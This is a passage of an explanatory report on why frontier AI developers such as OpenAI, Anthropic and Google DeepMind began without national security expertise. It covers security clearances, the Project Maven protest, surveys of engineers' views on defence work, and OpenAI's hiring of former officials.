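# National security expertise inside AI companies: why it was scarce and how firms try to build it

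## What national security expertise is and why AI companies began without it

At a July 2025 Aspen Security Forum panel, *Cracking the Code* (2025), Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's first head of national security policy, said she thought she had been the first person at the company, with perhaps one exception, to have any national security background.

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, analyse satellite images and answer questions about chemistry, so armies want to use them, foreign governments have reason to copy them, and somebody planning an attack may want their help. Most people who specialise in these matters work in the national security community, which means the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories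 and the government departments around them. National security expertise is the working knowledge that people gain there. The frontier developers started with almost none of it and have been seriously trying to acquire it only since about 2024.

### Three kinds of expertise

National security expertise covers three largely separate bodies of knowledge. A lawyer with twenty years at the Pentagon may not know whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, and a chemist who does know may never have read a defence contract.

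Mulligan herself brought knowledge of policy and of military customers. In UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), an interview with her old law school, she described days spent designing guardrails, structuring agreements with the Defense Department and negotiating their terms. Deciding where in the military a model should go first depends on this knowledge. At Aspen she argued for starting with the military health system rather than war-fighting, where she wanted more testing before anyone relied on the models. She could not have proposed this without knowing that the Defense Health Agency exists and is short of money.

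Knowledge of foreign threats means knowing whom other states' intelligence services recruit, what they steal and how. An AI company needs this knowledge to decide which employees may handle its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* summarises a 2026 US presidential memorandum that directs the National Security Agency to help willing companies vet their personnel and harden their data centres.

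A company needs weapons knowledge to decide whether it can sell a new model without extra safeguards. If a tester asks the model how to build a nuclear warhead and gets a fluent, detailed answer, an engineer can't tell whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense. Reading won't settle the question, because US rules treat all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as secret unless the government has declassified it. The company needs someone who already has this knowledge and was legally allowed to acquire it.

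### Clearances and the rule on US persons

That last condition involves security clearances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, the glossary to the US rules for companies that handle government secrets, defines a personnel clearance as a determination that an individual is eligible for classified information up to a stated level. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and they reflect the damage a leak could do, from "damage" to national security up to "exceptionally grave damage". To get access, an eligible person must also have a need to know the particular information, according to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most cleared companies. A former official who joins an AI company therefore can't keep reading secrets out of general interest, whatever clearance they once held.

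A facility clearance is the equivalent decision about a company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, neither a contractor nor its employees may see anything classified until the government has made that decision. A company can't apply for a clearance itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and only for work that requires access to classified information. A start-up with no classified customers therefore can't get a clearance, however many former intelligence officers it employs. Under the same regulation, a company may not use its clearance in advertising, though it may advertise jobs that require one. This is one reason outsiders often have to infer a company's status from its job postings.

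"US person" is a term from export control, and it is wider than "citizen". A working definition in Boston College's *Key Definitions* takes in citizens, green card holders, refugees, people with asylum and entities incorporated in the United States. Only US persons may receive controlled items, software or information without an export licence, according to Stanford's *US Person* (2021), unless an exception applies. The rule reaches inside the office: to show controlled technical data to a foreign colleague at the next desk counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. A green card holder is a US person and passes this test, but ordinarily can't get a clearance, for which one must be a citizen. (Non-citizens can at most receive a limited authorisation, up to Secret.)

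Both restrictions weigh heavily on AI companies because of who works there. The Institute for Law & AI, in its November 2025 study *Building AI Surge Capacity*, judges that many researchers at the frontier companies are foreign nationals. It also notes that most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad, though some of them have surely become citizens since.

### Laboratories without classified customers

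None of this machinery mattered to the frontier developers when they began. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by private donations. Dario Amodei and several colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. All three companies hired from university departments and large technology firms, where machine-learning researchers worked.

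They also had no obvious reason to look elsewhere, for counterintelligence officers for example, when advanced AI seemed likely to be at least a decade away. Altman recalled in OpenAI's testimony to the Senate commerce committee that AI was then "a niche tool for researchers". He also recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told senators in 2016 that artificial general intelligence, a system able to work at human level in many fields, was probably between 10 and 100 years away.

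When products did arrive, the buyers were consumers and other businesses. In a comment for CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri contrasted the frontier developers, which sold mostly to other private companies and governed themselves, with the defense industrial base, where the government is the ultimate client of a few large military suppliers. A maker of fighter aircraft employs cleared staff because its customer requires them, and retired officers because they know the customer. OpenAI had no customer that required such staff. Google is a partial exception, since it worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, before employees' protests in 2018.

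AI companies started working with the government late, but the work then grew quickly. OpenAI's first federal partnership, by Mulligan's account, was with the US national laboratories. OpenAI announced it in January 2025, nine years after its founding, and installed its model weights on a classified government supercomputer, the first time it had placed them outside its own infrastructure. By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, said at Aspen that the Pentagon at first asked mainly for the companies' time and expertise, to help work out what the models could do for it. A year later the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Defense Department had earmarked for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year.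 That figure indicates the scale of the spending but overstates what the frontier developers themselves received, because the nine include firms that merely own a large stake in a company with an award.

### Is AI the first technology of its kind?

Mulligan has a broader explanation for the gap. She said at Aspen that AI is the first technology of such consequence in American history that the private sector alone has developed. She repeated the claim to UCLA Law in March 2026, adding that the government had "no direct" involvement in AI, whereas it had a direct stake in electricity, nuclear fission, the internet, the human genome project and GPS.

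Other officials have made similar claims, with varying care. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said only that many of the technological leaps "of the last 80 years" came out of public research and funding, whereas private companies lead in AI (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). Three days before leaving office, he told reporters that AI development sits outside government and security clearances, unlike atomic weapons, space and the internet (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He went further in a later podcast interview, *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, saying that the government "really had very little to do with" AI development.

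The strong version of the claim is historically wrong, because the government had a good deal to do with AI and rather little to do with the beginnings of electricity.

*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) dates the military's interest in AI to the field's earliest years. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) started several lines of AI research soon after a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and it funded a laboratory at MIT in 1963. Horizon notes that the Energy Department has also funded AI and computing research for decades. The AI companies founded after 2010 built on research that public money had sustained through long periods when there was little to sell.

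Electricity is a poor example for the opposite reason. Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in Manhattan in 1882 with private investors' money, and Washington became a large-scale builder of power systems only in the 1930s. When Mulligan expanded on the comparison at Aspen, she described the government helping to make electricity safe for people to use, which is regulation of something others had already invented. Her employer has offered another awkward case. In an economic blueprint published that January, OpenAI (2025) praised the American car industry as a union of private innovation and public support, but the army did not invent the car.

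Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that AI is "probably the first one since the railroad" among revolutionary technologies to come almost exclusively from the private sector. (The railroad did have federal land grants.) He said private firms may have done the work on nuclear weapons and space, but the government paid for it. Officials at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies often objected, citing DARPA, that they had funded AI research in the 1980s. He thought this was beside the point, because the question for them was how fast they could put this year's commercial models to use.

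Buchanan's remark about who paid explains the missing expertise better than any claim to a historical first. When the government pays for secret work, it requires the contractor to have a facility clearance, a security officer and cleared employees. After some decades, the contractor has many employees who have worked in both government and industry. The government did not pay to train the frontier models, so nothing obliged their makers to hire such people. DARPA's grants to a university laboratory in the 1960s were unlikely to supply cleared staff to a company founded in 2015.

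Mulligan's job is to build partnerships between OpenAI and the government, and her account of a past in which the government always "had a seat at the table" helps her argue for them. But her narrower observation, that officials were absent this time, has support from the government side. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Radha Plumb, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said private companies were at the leading edge of AI development, often with commercial uses in mind.

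### The government's own shortage

Government, in turn, is short of AI expertise. Mulligan said at Aspen that officials take AI seriously when they understand it, and she strongly implied that many did not. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the vast majority of the country's AI security talent, meaning people with the technical skill to identify, contain and repair AI failures that threaten national security, work outside government. The frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which one of the institute's interviewees considered the government's leading group for assessing AI models, had a staff of slightly over 20.

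The institute relied on interviews and public documents, counted only US citizens, and calls its map of the private sector a best guess. It could not estimate how many such people the National Security Agency employs, because the agency's work is secret. This is a serious gap, since the agency is one of the likelier places to find them. Still, the finding is broadly consistent with a 2021 report by Tarraf and colleagues that the Defense Department lacked clear means of recruiting, developing or even keeping track of its AI specialists.

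Money is much of the reason. Top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. The government can hire when it tries, and Buchanan recalled bringing in probably more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. But it also loses people. The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 specialists for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and a number of them have since left. The White House gave the department's cybersecurity agency new AI duties in 2026. By then the agency had lost about a third of its staff within a year, according to Horizon, which has an interest in the shortage because it runs fellowships that place technologists in government. The 2026 memorandum orders the creation of a reserve of vetted outside experts whom agencies could call on.

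Such a reserve would still have to find people who understand both AI and national security. Interviewees told the institute that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and a field such as biosecurity are exceedingly rare. Pairing two specialists is a poor substitute in an emergency because they need a shared technical language, which usually takes longer to develop than the crisis lasts.

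## Google's Project Maven protest and the surveys of engineers that followed

Google had a military customer years before OpenAI or Anthropic did, and gave it up in 2018 after its employees protested. Two research groups later surveyed people across the industry, and most respondents did not share the protesters' position. The protest is therefore weak evidence about engineers in general, although people often cite it to explain why AI companies lacked national security expertise. In their account, engineers refused to work with the armed forces and their employers gave way, which is roughly what happened at Google.

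### The protest of 2018

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the analysis of drone footage. Its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so it wanted software that could pick out and label objects in the footage. The results fed into the selection of targets, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google worked on the software under an 18-month contract.

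The news sites Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March 2018. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April. They wanted him to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work (Gizmodo, 2018). Some then resigned. One of them told Gizmodo that they had grown more disappointed over a couple of months with how the company was treating people's concerns.

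Gizmodo called the resignations over Project Maven the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. "Mass" overstates the number, since The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen employees resigned, out of roughly 85,000 at the time. Only about one employee in twenty signed the protest letter.

The protest still led Google to give up renewing the contract. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let it expire in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The employees won less than they had asked for, because work on Maven continued for another nine months and, according to The Intercept's sources, Google had made no commitment to refuse other military contracts involving AI.

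### Google's return to defence work

Google returned to military work through its cloud business. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to a timeline in The Next Web. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. That July it and other companies signed contracts with the Pentagon's AI office, and in December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its own staff that runs on Google's Gemini chatbot.

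In March 2026 Google began supplying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to the Pentagon's workforce of three million. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the department was starting with unclassified networks because most of its users were there. Google signed a deal for classified work on 27 April, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That same day, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse it (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). Google did withdraw from a project on drone swarms.

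It is much harder to trace how Google staffed this work. In 2022 it set up a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, to sell to American public bodies, and hired Karen Dahut from Booz Allen Hamilton, a long-established Pentagon contractor, to run it. According to The Decoder, the subsidiary also spoke for Google about the classified deal, describing it as an extension of an agreement from the previous November. Like many suppliers, Google thus seems to have put people who know the customer into a separate sales organisation. It does not appear to have published how many former officials or cleared employees work there. It is also unclear how much contact they have with the Google DeepMind researchers who build Gemini, which would matter a good deal for whether the company as a whole has learned anything.

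The Fortune article cites Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, on why employees could stop a contract in 2018 but not in 2026. She said that layoffs and cost-cutting have left technology workers with less bargaining power, and that they never organised well because employers had always treated them generously. She also said Google learned from Maven and shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network where employees used to organise.

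By then the company could also point out that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted similar terms. In 2018 an engineer who objected to military work could threaten to leave for a competitor that did none, but that threat is weaker now.

### Were the protesters typical?

The first survey of engineers' views came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) took the title of their paper, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, from two answers at opposite ends of the range of opinion. They searched LinkedIn for people who listed skills such as machine learning or computer vision and worked at AI-heavy companies in six American metropolitan areas. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 of these people and got 160 responses, a rate of 4 per cent.

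CSET has since described the same survey differently, dating it to 2019 and reporting 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 per cent, which would mean nearly 12,000 invitations. The original report is safer to rely on because it documents its method at length. Only the focus groups that helped shape the questions met in 2019, with six people in San Francisco and nine in Boston.

Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 per cent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and just under a quarter felt negative. Few felt strongly, and slightly more of those who did were positive than negative. Respondents on the West Coast did not differ significantly from those on the East Coast, which weakens the view that the problem is one of Silicon Valley against Washington.

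Aiken and colleagues also asked respondents to give reasons in their own words. About 65 per cent said the most convincing reason to take such work was the chance to do good, most often for the country, while 59 per cent said the most convincing reason to refuse was the risk of doing harm. Some feared that their work would kill people directly, others that it would be used for mass surveillance. Most respondents answered both questions, so many apparently saw merit in both arguments.

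Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Each read one of five descriptions of a contract their employer was considering bidding on. Two were for predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, two were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and one was for AI in the Pentagon's back office. In each pair, one project served American efforts alone and the other involved allies. For disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on the American project and 81 per cent on the one with allies, compared with 42 per cent for the American battlefield project. Whether allies took part made no significant difference.

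The groups were very small, though. Nineteen people read about the American battlefield project, so 42 per cent means eight people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 23 to 64 per cent. For the American relief project, which 21 people read about, the interval is about 65 to 95 per cent. Aiken and colleagues also compared the two battlefield groups combined with the two humanitarian groups combined, and average willingness was clearly lower for battlefield work. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, although the percentages are imprecise.

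If their employer bid for the project, 36 per cent of respondents across all five versions said they would express interest in joining it, 24 per cent would do nothing and 20 per cent would avoid working on it. The least common choices were resigning and protesting or speaking out in public. In the battlefield versions, the most common response was to quietly avoid the project. Judging by these answers, the dozen or so people who left Google were very unusual, and the 4,000 who signed went further than most people who shared their doubts would.

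RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, then surveyed a larger group. The protests prompted the study. Ryseff's recruitment plan for it, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, cited petitions and walkouts that had directly affected the Defense Department. The Pentagon paid for the study through its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Office of Net Assessment, according to the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. RAND drew its respondents from three large Silicon Valley companies, defence contractors and the alumni of leading computer science departments.

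RAND asked respondents how comfortable they were with military uses of AI that varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and degree of human supervision. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with using AI to audit accounts, help after natural disasters, run supply lines and shoot down unmanned weapons. About a third of those at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*. Among all respondents, 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. RAND concluded that there was no unbridgeable divide.

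When CSET compared the two surveys, it pointed out that engineers can be comfortable with a military use of AI without being willing to work on it. Someone may be comfortable with the army using AI to intercept drones and still not want to spend three years building the system. RAND's question about comfort therefore probably makes engineers look more available for military work than they are.

If a third of Google's engineers had similar objections in 2018, the letter reached only some of those who might have agreed with it. Maven's software labelled objects in support of lethal strikes but left the decisions to humans, which put it somewhere in the middle of RAND's scenarios. The protesters probably spoke for a substantial minority of their colleagues on that kind of work, but their demand that Google refuse all military work went well beyond the views of most of the industry.

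### Who answered, and whom they trusted

All of these findings come from people who chose to answer. The Department of Defense had assumed a 10 per cent response rate in its plans for the RAND survey, but only 1.1 per cent responded, or 1,178 people. Engineers who despise the Pentagon may have ignored a survey it was paying for, or they may equally have welcomed the chance to tell it what they thought.

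Aiken and colleagues sent part of their sample an invitation that did not mention defence or security, and the response rate barely changed, which suggests that the topic did not put people off. This is mildly reassuring about CSET's sample, although people with no strong opinion on a subject are the least likely to answer a survey about it. If the engineers who did not respond are mostly indifferent, both surveys overstate how strongly engineers feel either way.

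The engineers' trust in the military was lower than their willingness to work with it. CSET asked 75 people how far they trusted various bodies to develop AI in the public's interest. More than three-quarters trusted their own employer and academia, while only a minority trusted the US military. In a 2018 survey that Aiken and colleagues used for comparison, Americans in general ranked the military second only to university researchers for trust. The engineers were not hostile to government in general. They rated DARPA favourably and most liked the Navy, but their opinion of the National Security Agency leaned slightly negative.

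The low opinion of the National Security Agency predates Maven. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked thousands of secret documents about the agency's surveillance. The agency's first chief risk officer, who took the job shortly afterwards, recalled in an essay for CNAS (2026) that the agency had lost public trust and that people in the technology industry, "from CEOs to engineers", saw it differently from how it saw itself.

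In CSET's survey, respondents who knew more about the Defense Department, or who had worked on one of its projects, tended to be more positive about it. Familiarity may improve engineers' views, which would support RAND's recommendation of more meetings between engineers and military staff. But people who dislike the military may instead avoid its projects and so never become familiar with them. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, because each questioned people only once.

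Most engineers knew very little about the subject. Two-thirds of CSET's respondents had never heard of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted a few weeks before the survey began. Many also did not know about their own employers' defense contracts. Federal contract records showed that 63 per cent currently worked for a company that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015, but only just over half said they had ever worked for one.

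The Pentagon had hoped its principles would help. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, said in February 2020 that if such principles had been in place three years earlier, "maybe we would have a different outcome". When Aiken and colleagues gave respondents a link to the principles, over half said they made no difference to their willingness, and nearly all the rest became more willing. Shanahan may therefore have been right about some undecided people, but the principles probably would not have swayed those angry enough to resign.

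### How few engineers had served

RAND also asked respondents about military service, which bears more directly on expertise than their attitudes do. Less than 2 per cent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the US armed forces, compared with almost 20 per cent of the software engineers in the defense industrial base (Edwards, 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). For comparison, veterans made up 6.1 per cent of American adults in 2023, according to a count RAND published later.

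At the Silicon Valley rate, a company with 1,000 engineers would have at most 20 who had served. At the contractors' rate, it would have about 200, enough to put one or two on every team of eight. If the company mirrored the adult population, it would have 61.

With a response rate of about 1 per cent, those figures could easily be off. Suppose veterans were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about the military, which seems plausible. If their true share of the workforce is *p*, their share of the responses is

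2*p* / (2*p* + (1 − *p*)).

Setting this equal to 0.02 gives *p* = 0.02/1.98, or about 1 per cent. The company then has 10 veterans rather than 20. The same correction reduces the defence contractors' figure from 200 to 111.

| | Share reported | Veterans per 1,000 engineers | If veterans were twice as likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley companies | under 2% | at most 20 | about 10 |
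| Defense industrial base | almost 20% | about 200 | about 111 |
| US adults, 2023 (for comparison) | 6.1% | 61 | – |

Response bias could explain the whole gap between the two groups only if veterans' readiness to answer, relative to non-veterans', were about twelve times greater at the contractors than in Silicon Valley, and it's hard to see why it would be. The small number of veterans is a more serious worry. If the Silicon Valley group was about a third of the sample, say 390 people, then 2 per cent of it is fewer than eight veterans, and replies from three or four more would have changed the figure noticeably.

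Comparing Silicon Valley with the general population makes its share of veterans look more unusual than it is. Veterans tend to be older than other Americans, while most of CSET's respondents, who did similar jobs, were between 25 and 44. Only 28 per cent of veterans, or 1.7 per cent of all adults, served after the attacks of September 2001. The share among working-age adults must be higher, but it is well below 20 per cent. Immigration also matters, because about a fifth of CSET's respondents who gave their citizenship were not Americans, and few people who grew up abroad have served in the US forces. The contractors' share is arguably more unusual than Silicon Valley's. It is three times the national share, probably because these companies recruit from the military, which is their customer.

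Military service is also a poor measure of national security expertise. Under RAND's question, a former navy cook counts as a veteran, but a civilian who spent twenty years at the CIA or a physicist from a nuclear weapons laboratory does not. The figure is at best a crude measure of how many engineers know the military as a customer, and it is almost useless for judging what they know about foreign threats or weapons.

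Neither survey specifically sampled employees of today's frontier AI developers. RAND closed its survey in April 2021, when Anthropic had barely started and OpenAI was a small laboratory without a chatbot product. The results describe the workforce from which these companies later recruited, so their early engineers may well have included a similar share of veterans, though nobody has shown this.

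No survey of engineers from 2025 or 2026 comparable with RAND's appears to be public, nor does any count of the veterans or former officials on a frontier developer's staff. There is a recent poll of the general public. In February 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 1,976 American adults for a Washington think tank and found that most of them thought technology companies should be allowed to set limits on the use of their AI (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026)). Majorities across party lines also wanted humans to keep control of military AI, so the engineers who worried about unsupervised lethal force in 2021 seem to have had a concern that most of the public shares.

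### Two cultures on paper

Some people attribute the gap to culture rather than opinion. They argue that few people move comfortably between the Pentagon and software companies because the Pentagon runs on rank and procedure and software companies do not. Voss and Ryseff (2022) tested this idea for RAND in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*. They matched the language in official documents from the Defense Department and Silicon Valley companies to five types of organisational culture: Hierarchy (rules and rank), Adhocracy (improvisation and new ideas), Market (competition and results), Clan (teamwork and loyalty) and Sense of Duty.

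The two sides differed most on Sense of Duty, more than on Hierarchy, where most people would have expected the widest gap. They were closest on Clan and also notably close on Adhocracy. The companies put more weight on Market, but the difference was fairly small.

Official documents show how an organisation wants its members to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. The Pentagon's leaders have said for years that they want to become more innovative and agile, so their documents would probably use those words even if a programmer at an air base noticed no change. The convergence on Adhocracy may mean only that the Pentagon has adopted Silicon Valley's vocabulary. The result on Sense of Duty is harder to explain away, because software companies could easily have written about duty and apparently seldom did.

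If the finding is right, a former official who joins a company can get used to fewer rules but may find it harder to work with colleagues who don't think of their job as service to a country, and who may come from a dozen countries. The same difference could make engineers slow to ask the official for advice. This is a guess, because Voss and Ryseff studied documents rather than people who had changed jobs.

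### Did employees keep the expertise out?

At Google they did, to some extent. The contract for Maven gave the company a reason to employ people who understood the military, and another four and a half years passed before it won its share of the big cloud contract. A company that had kept working on Maven throughout would probably have come to 2022 with more experienced staff. But its managers chose to give in. Microsoft faced the same pressure in October 2018, when employees published an open letter asking it to withdraw from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud project. Microsoft stayed in and won the contract a year later. (The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2021, for reasons that had nothing to do with the protest.)

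Opposition to military work also has a less visible effect on where people apply for jobs. Some of CSET's respondents said that concerns about the Defense Department had affected where they chose to work or which projects they took on, and this was more common than falling out with colleagues over it. People who object to military work can join a company that does none, which then fills up with employees who would object if it started. This could well have happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which attracted people with strong views about the dangers of AI, but the surveys can't show whether it did.

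Among CSET's respondents who felt positive about defence work, the drawbacks that stood out were under-resourced projects and the requirements for security clearances and classification. Only 6 per cent of those with negative views picked these, because they already objected to what the Pentagon might do with their work. One respondent wrote that dropping the clearance requirement would make them more willing, and another wanted the Pentagon to admit international researchers. The government sets these rules, so a company can do little about them, and they would have affected even a staff entirely in favour of defence work.

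Employee opposition therefore looks like a secondary cause, mainly of companies' unfamiliarity with the military as a customer. It delayed Google in gaining that familiarity and may have discouraged other companies from seeking it. It does not explain why OpenAI, which had no Pentagon contract to protest, employed almost nobody with a security background. It explains even less why companies lacked counterintelligence officers and weapons specialists. Google's 2018 principles ruled out building weapons, but a company could fully comply with that rule and still hire a chemist to test its models' answers about nerve agents.

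## OpenAI's first national security hires and what they were asked to do

At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, Katrina Mulligan said she was probably the first person at OpenAI with a security background, except for "maybe Anna Makanju". She said she had joined about a year and a half earlier, before two-thirds of the company's employees. OpenAI has since hired many former officials, and its job advertisements describe how it wants security staff to advise the people who build and sell its models.

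### Was Mulligan the first?

Mulligan was probably the second OpenAI employee with a national security background. Makanju, the vice president of global affairs when Mulligan arrived, had substantial experience. She had been director for Russia at the National Security Council and had worked on NATO policy at the Pentagon. OpenAI's board had also included people with some security experience. Will Hurd, a former undercover CIA officer who became a Texas congressman, was a director from 2021 to 2023, as was Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown centre that surveyed engineers about defence work. But directors attend only a few meetings a year, and an engineer with a question about export controls is unlikely to call one.

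Phoebe Wells of ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, describes Felipe Millon as OpenAI's first government hire and says he had worked at Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, and Amazon's cloud business. She doesn't say when he started. If he joined before Mulligan, OpenAI already employed someone who knew the military as a customer, which would further complicate the claim.

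Mulligan's figure of two-thirds is plausible. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 3,000 by the middle of 2025. If it had grown to 900 by early 2024 and nobody had left since, 70 per cent of the staff at the time of the panel would have joined after her. This growth made her job harder, because a company that triples in eighteen months has to teach most of its staff what it had already taught the others.

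Her starting date is less certain. She dates it to about January 2024, and the investigation *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* gives February. A ClearanceJobs account of a later conference says she joined when ChatGPT was barely six months old, which would mean mid-2023. But it also says GPT-4 arrived after she did, and OpenAI released that model less than four months after ChatGPT. Early 2024 is more credible because the ClearanceJobs dates are inconsistent.

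### From a ban on military use to a policy team

Mulligan's start date matters because in January 2024 OpenAI changed its usage policies, which had prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its products. OpenAI quietly removed those words, and a week later reports appeared that it was working on software for the Pentagon (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). Makanju confirmed that the work concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore seems to have allowed military customers before it hired somebody who knew them. Mulligan might have argued for the change from inside if she had joined in 2023, but the likelier date is after the change was made.

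In October 2024, nine months after the rule change, OpenAI said it had kept its bans on using the technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons (OpenAI, 2024). It also said that its Product Policy and National Security teams now led a formal review of each proposed national security use, so the security team had a recognised part in deciding which government work to accept.

Mulligan had spent nearly 20 years at the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the National Security Council. In a critical newsletter in *The Supply Side*, matt728243 writes that she also led the Obama White House's media response to the Snowden leaks. If so, she had worked on the affair that lowered engineers' opinion of the National Security Agency. She told UCLA Law that she moved because she had become convinced that AI companies, rather than the government, would make the decade's most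 important national security decisions.

She has worked mainly with government customers. In June 2025 The Washington Times (2025) called her head of federal partnerships and reported that she was working on four projects involving the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the industrial base. Two weeks later OpenAI (2025) gathered its government business into a unit called OpenAI for Government, where she now leads national security. The unit's first new contract was a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, for administrative work such as improving health care for service members and their families. The unit also offers custom national security models to a few customers.

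Paul Nakasone, who had run the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. He also joined the board's new safety and security committee, which advised the other directors and, in September 2024, gained the power to delay the release of a model. As a director, Nakasone oversees the chief executive, so he has more formal power than any of the former officials on the staff. In October OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey to run its information security. He had spent a decade at Palantir, a large supplier of software to the Pentagon.

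Sasha Baker, who heads the National Security Policy team, was previously acting under secretary of defense for policy, one of the most senior civilian jobs at the Pentagon. Her team is part of Global Affairs, the department that deals with governments and public policy. UCLA Law describes Mulligan as the first head of national security policy and partnerships, so OpenAI appears to have split her job as the work grew, giving policy to Baker and leaving Mulligan with customers. The split should keep the person who wants a contract signed from also deciding what it forbids, but the separation is incomplete, since Mulligan said in 2026 that she still designed guardrails as well as negotiating agreements.

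In 2026 OpenAI also recruited Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan. He leads Strategic Futures, a new team working on policy for the most advanced models and on the company's own governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). Ball specializes in AI policy rather than security, but his team is to work closely with the national security staff, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI taps Trump's former AI adviser* (2026). Brian Fishman, who had directed counterterrorism policy at Facebook, joined the Product Policy team to work on preventing people from using AI for violence or political manipulation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*.

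The most senior recruit so far is Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI made him senior counsellor for national security modernisation, a new position advising the company's leaders (The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026)). He will also help OpenAI's teams understand what security organisations around the world need, but most of his work will be with outside organisations. Business Standard reports that he will work with governments, companies, universities and allies, and advise them on policy changes that would let them use more AI. At the Army he worked on adopting new technology faster and reforming procurement, so he knows from experience how the military buys things and why it takes so long.

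### How security staff should inform their colleagues

OpenAI's job advertisements are a good guide to how it wants security knowledge to reach its engineers, but job advertisements usually make an organisation look more orderly than it is.

The most practical of these jobs is in Product Policy, the team that writes the rules for ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products. If an intelligence agency wanted to use a model to sort reports about smuggling, the person in this job would compare the request with OpenAI's rules on national security use, and help revise the rules if they didn't cover it. In a difficult case, they would write a decision brief setting out the choice for managers. They would help technical colleagues assess the risks and test whether the model was fit for the task, then take the project through the company's required safety reviews. They would also help investigators decide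 which hostile or unauthorised uses to look for first.

In its advertisement for this work, OpenAI asks for at least four years' experience in national security or a similar field, and prefers people who are eligible for a security clearance. The company says that much of the groundwork is already in place and that it needs someone to carry it on.

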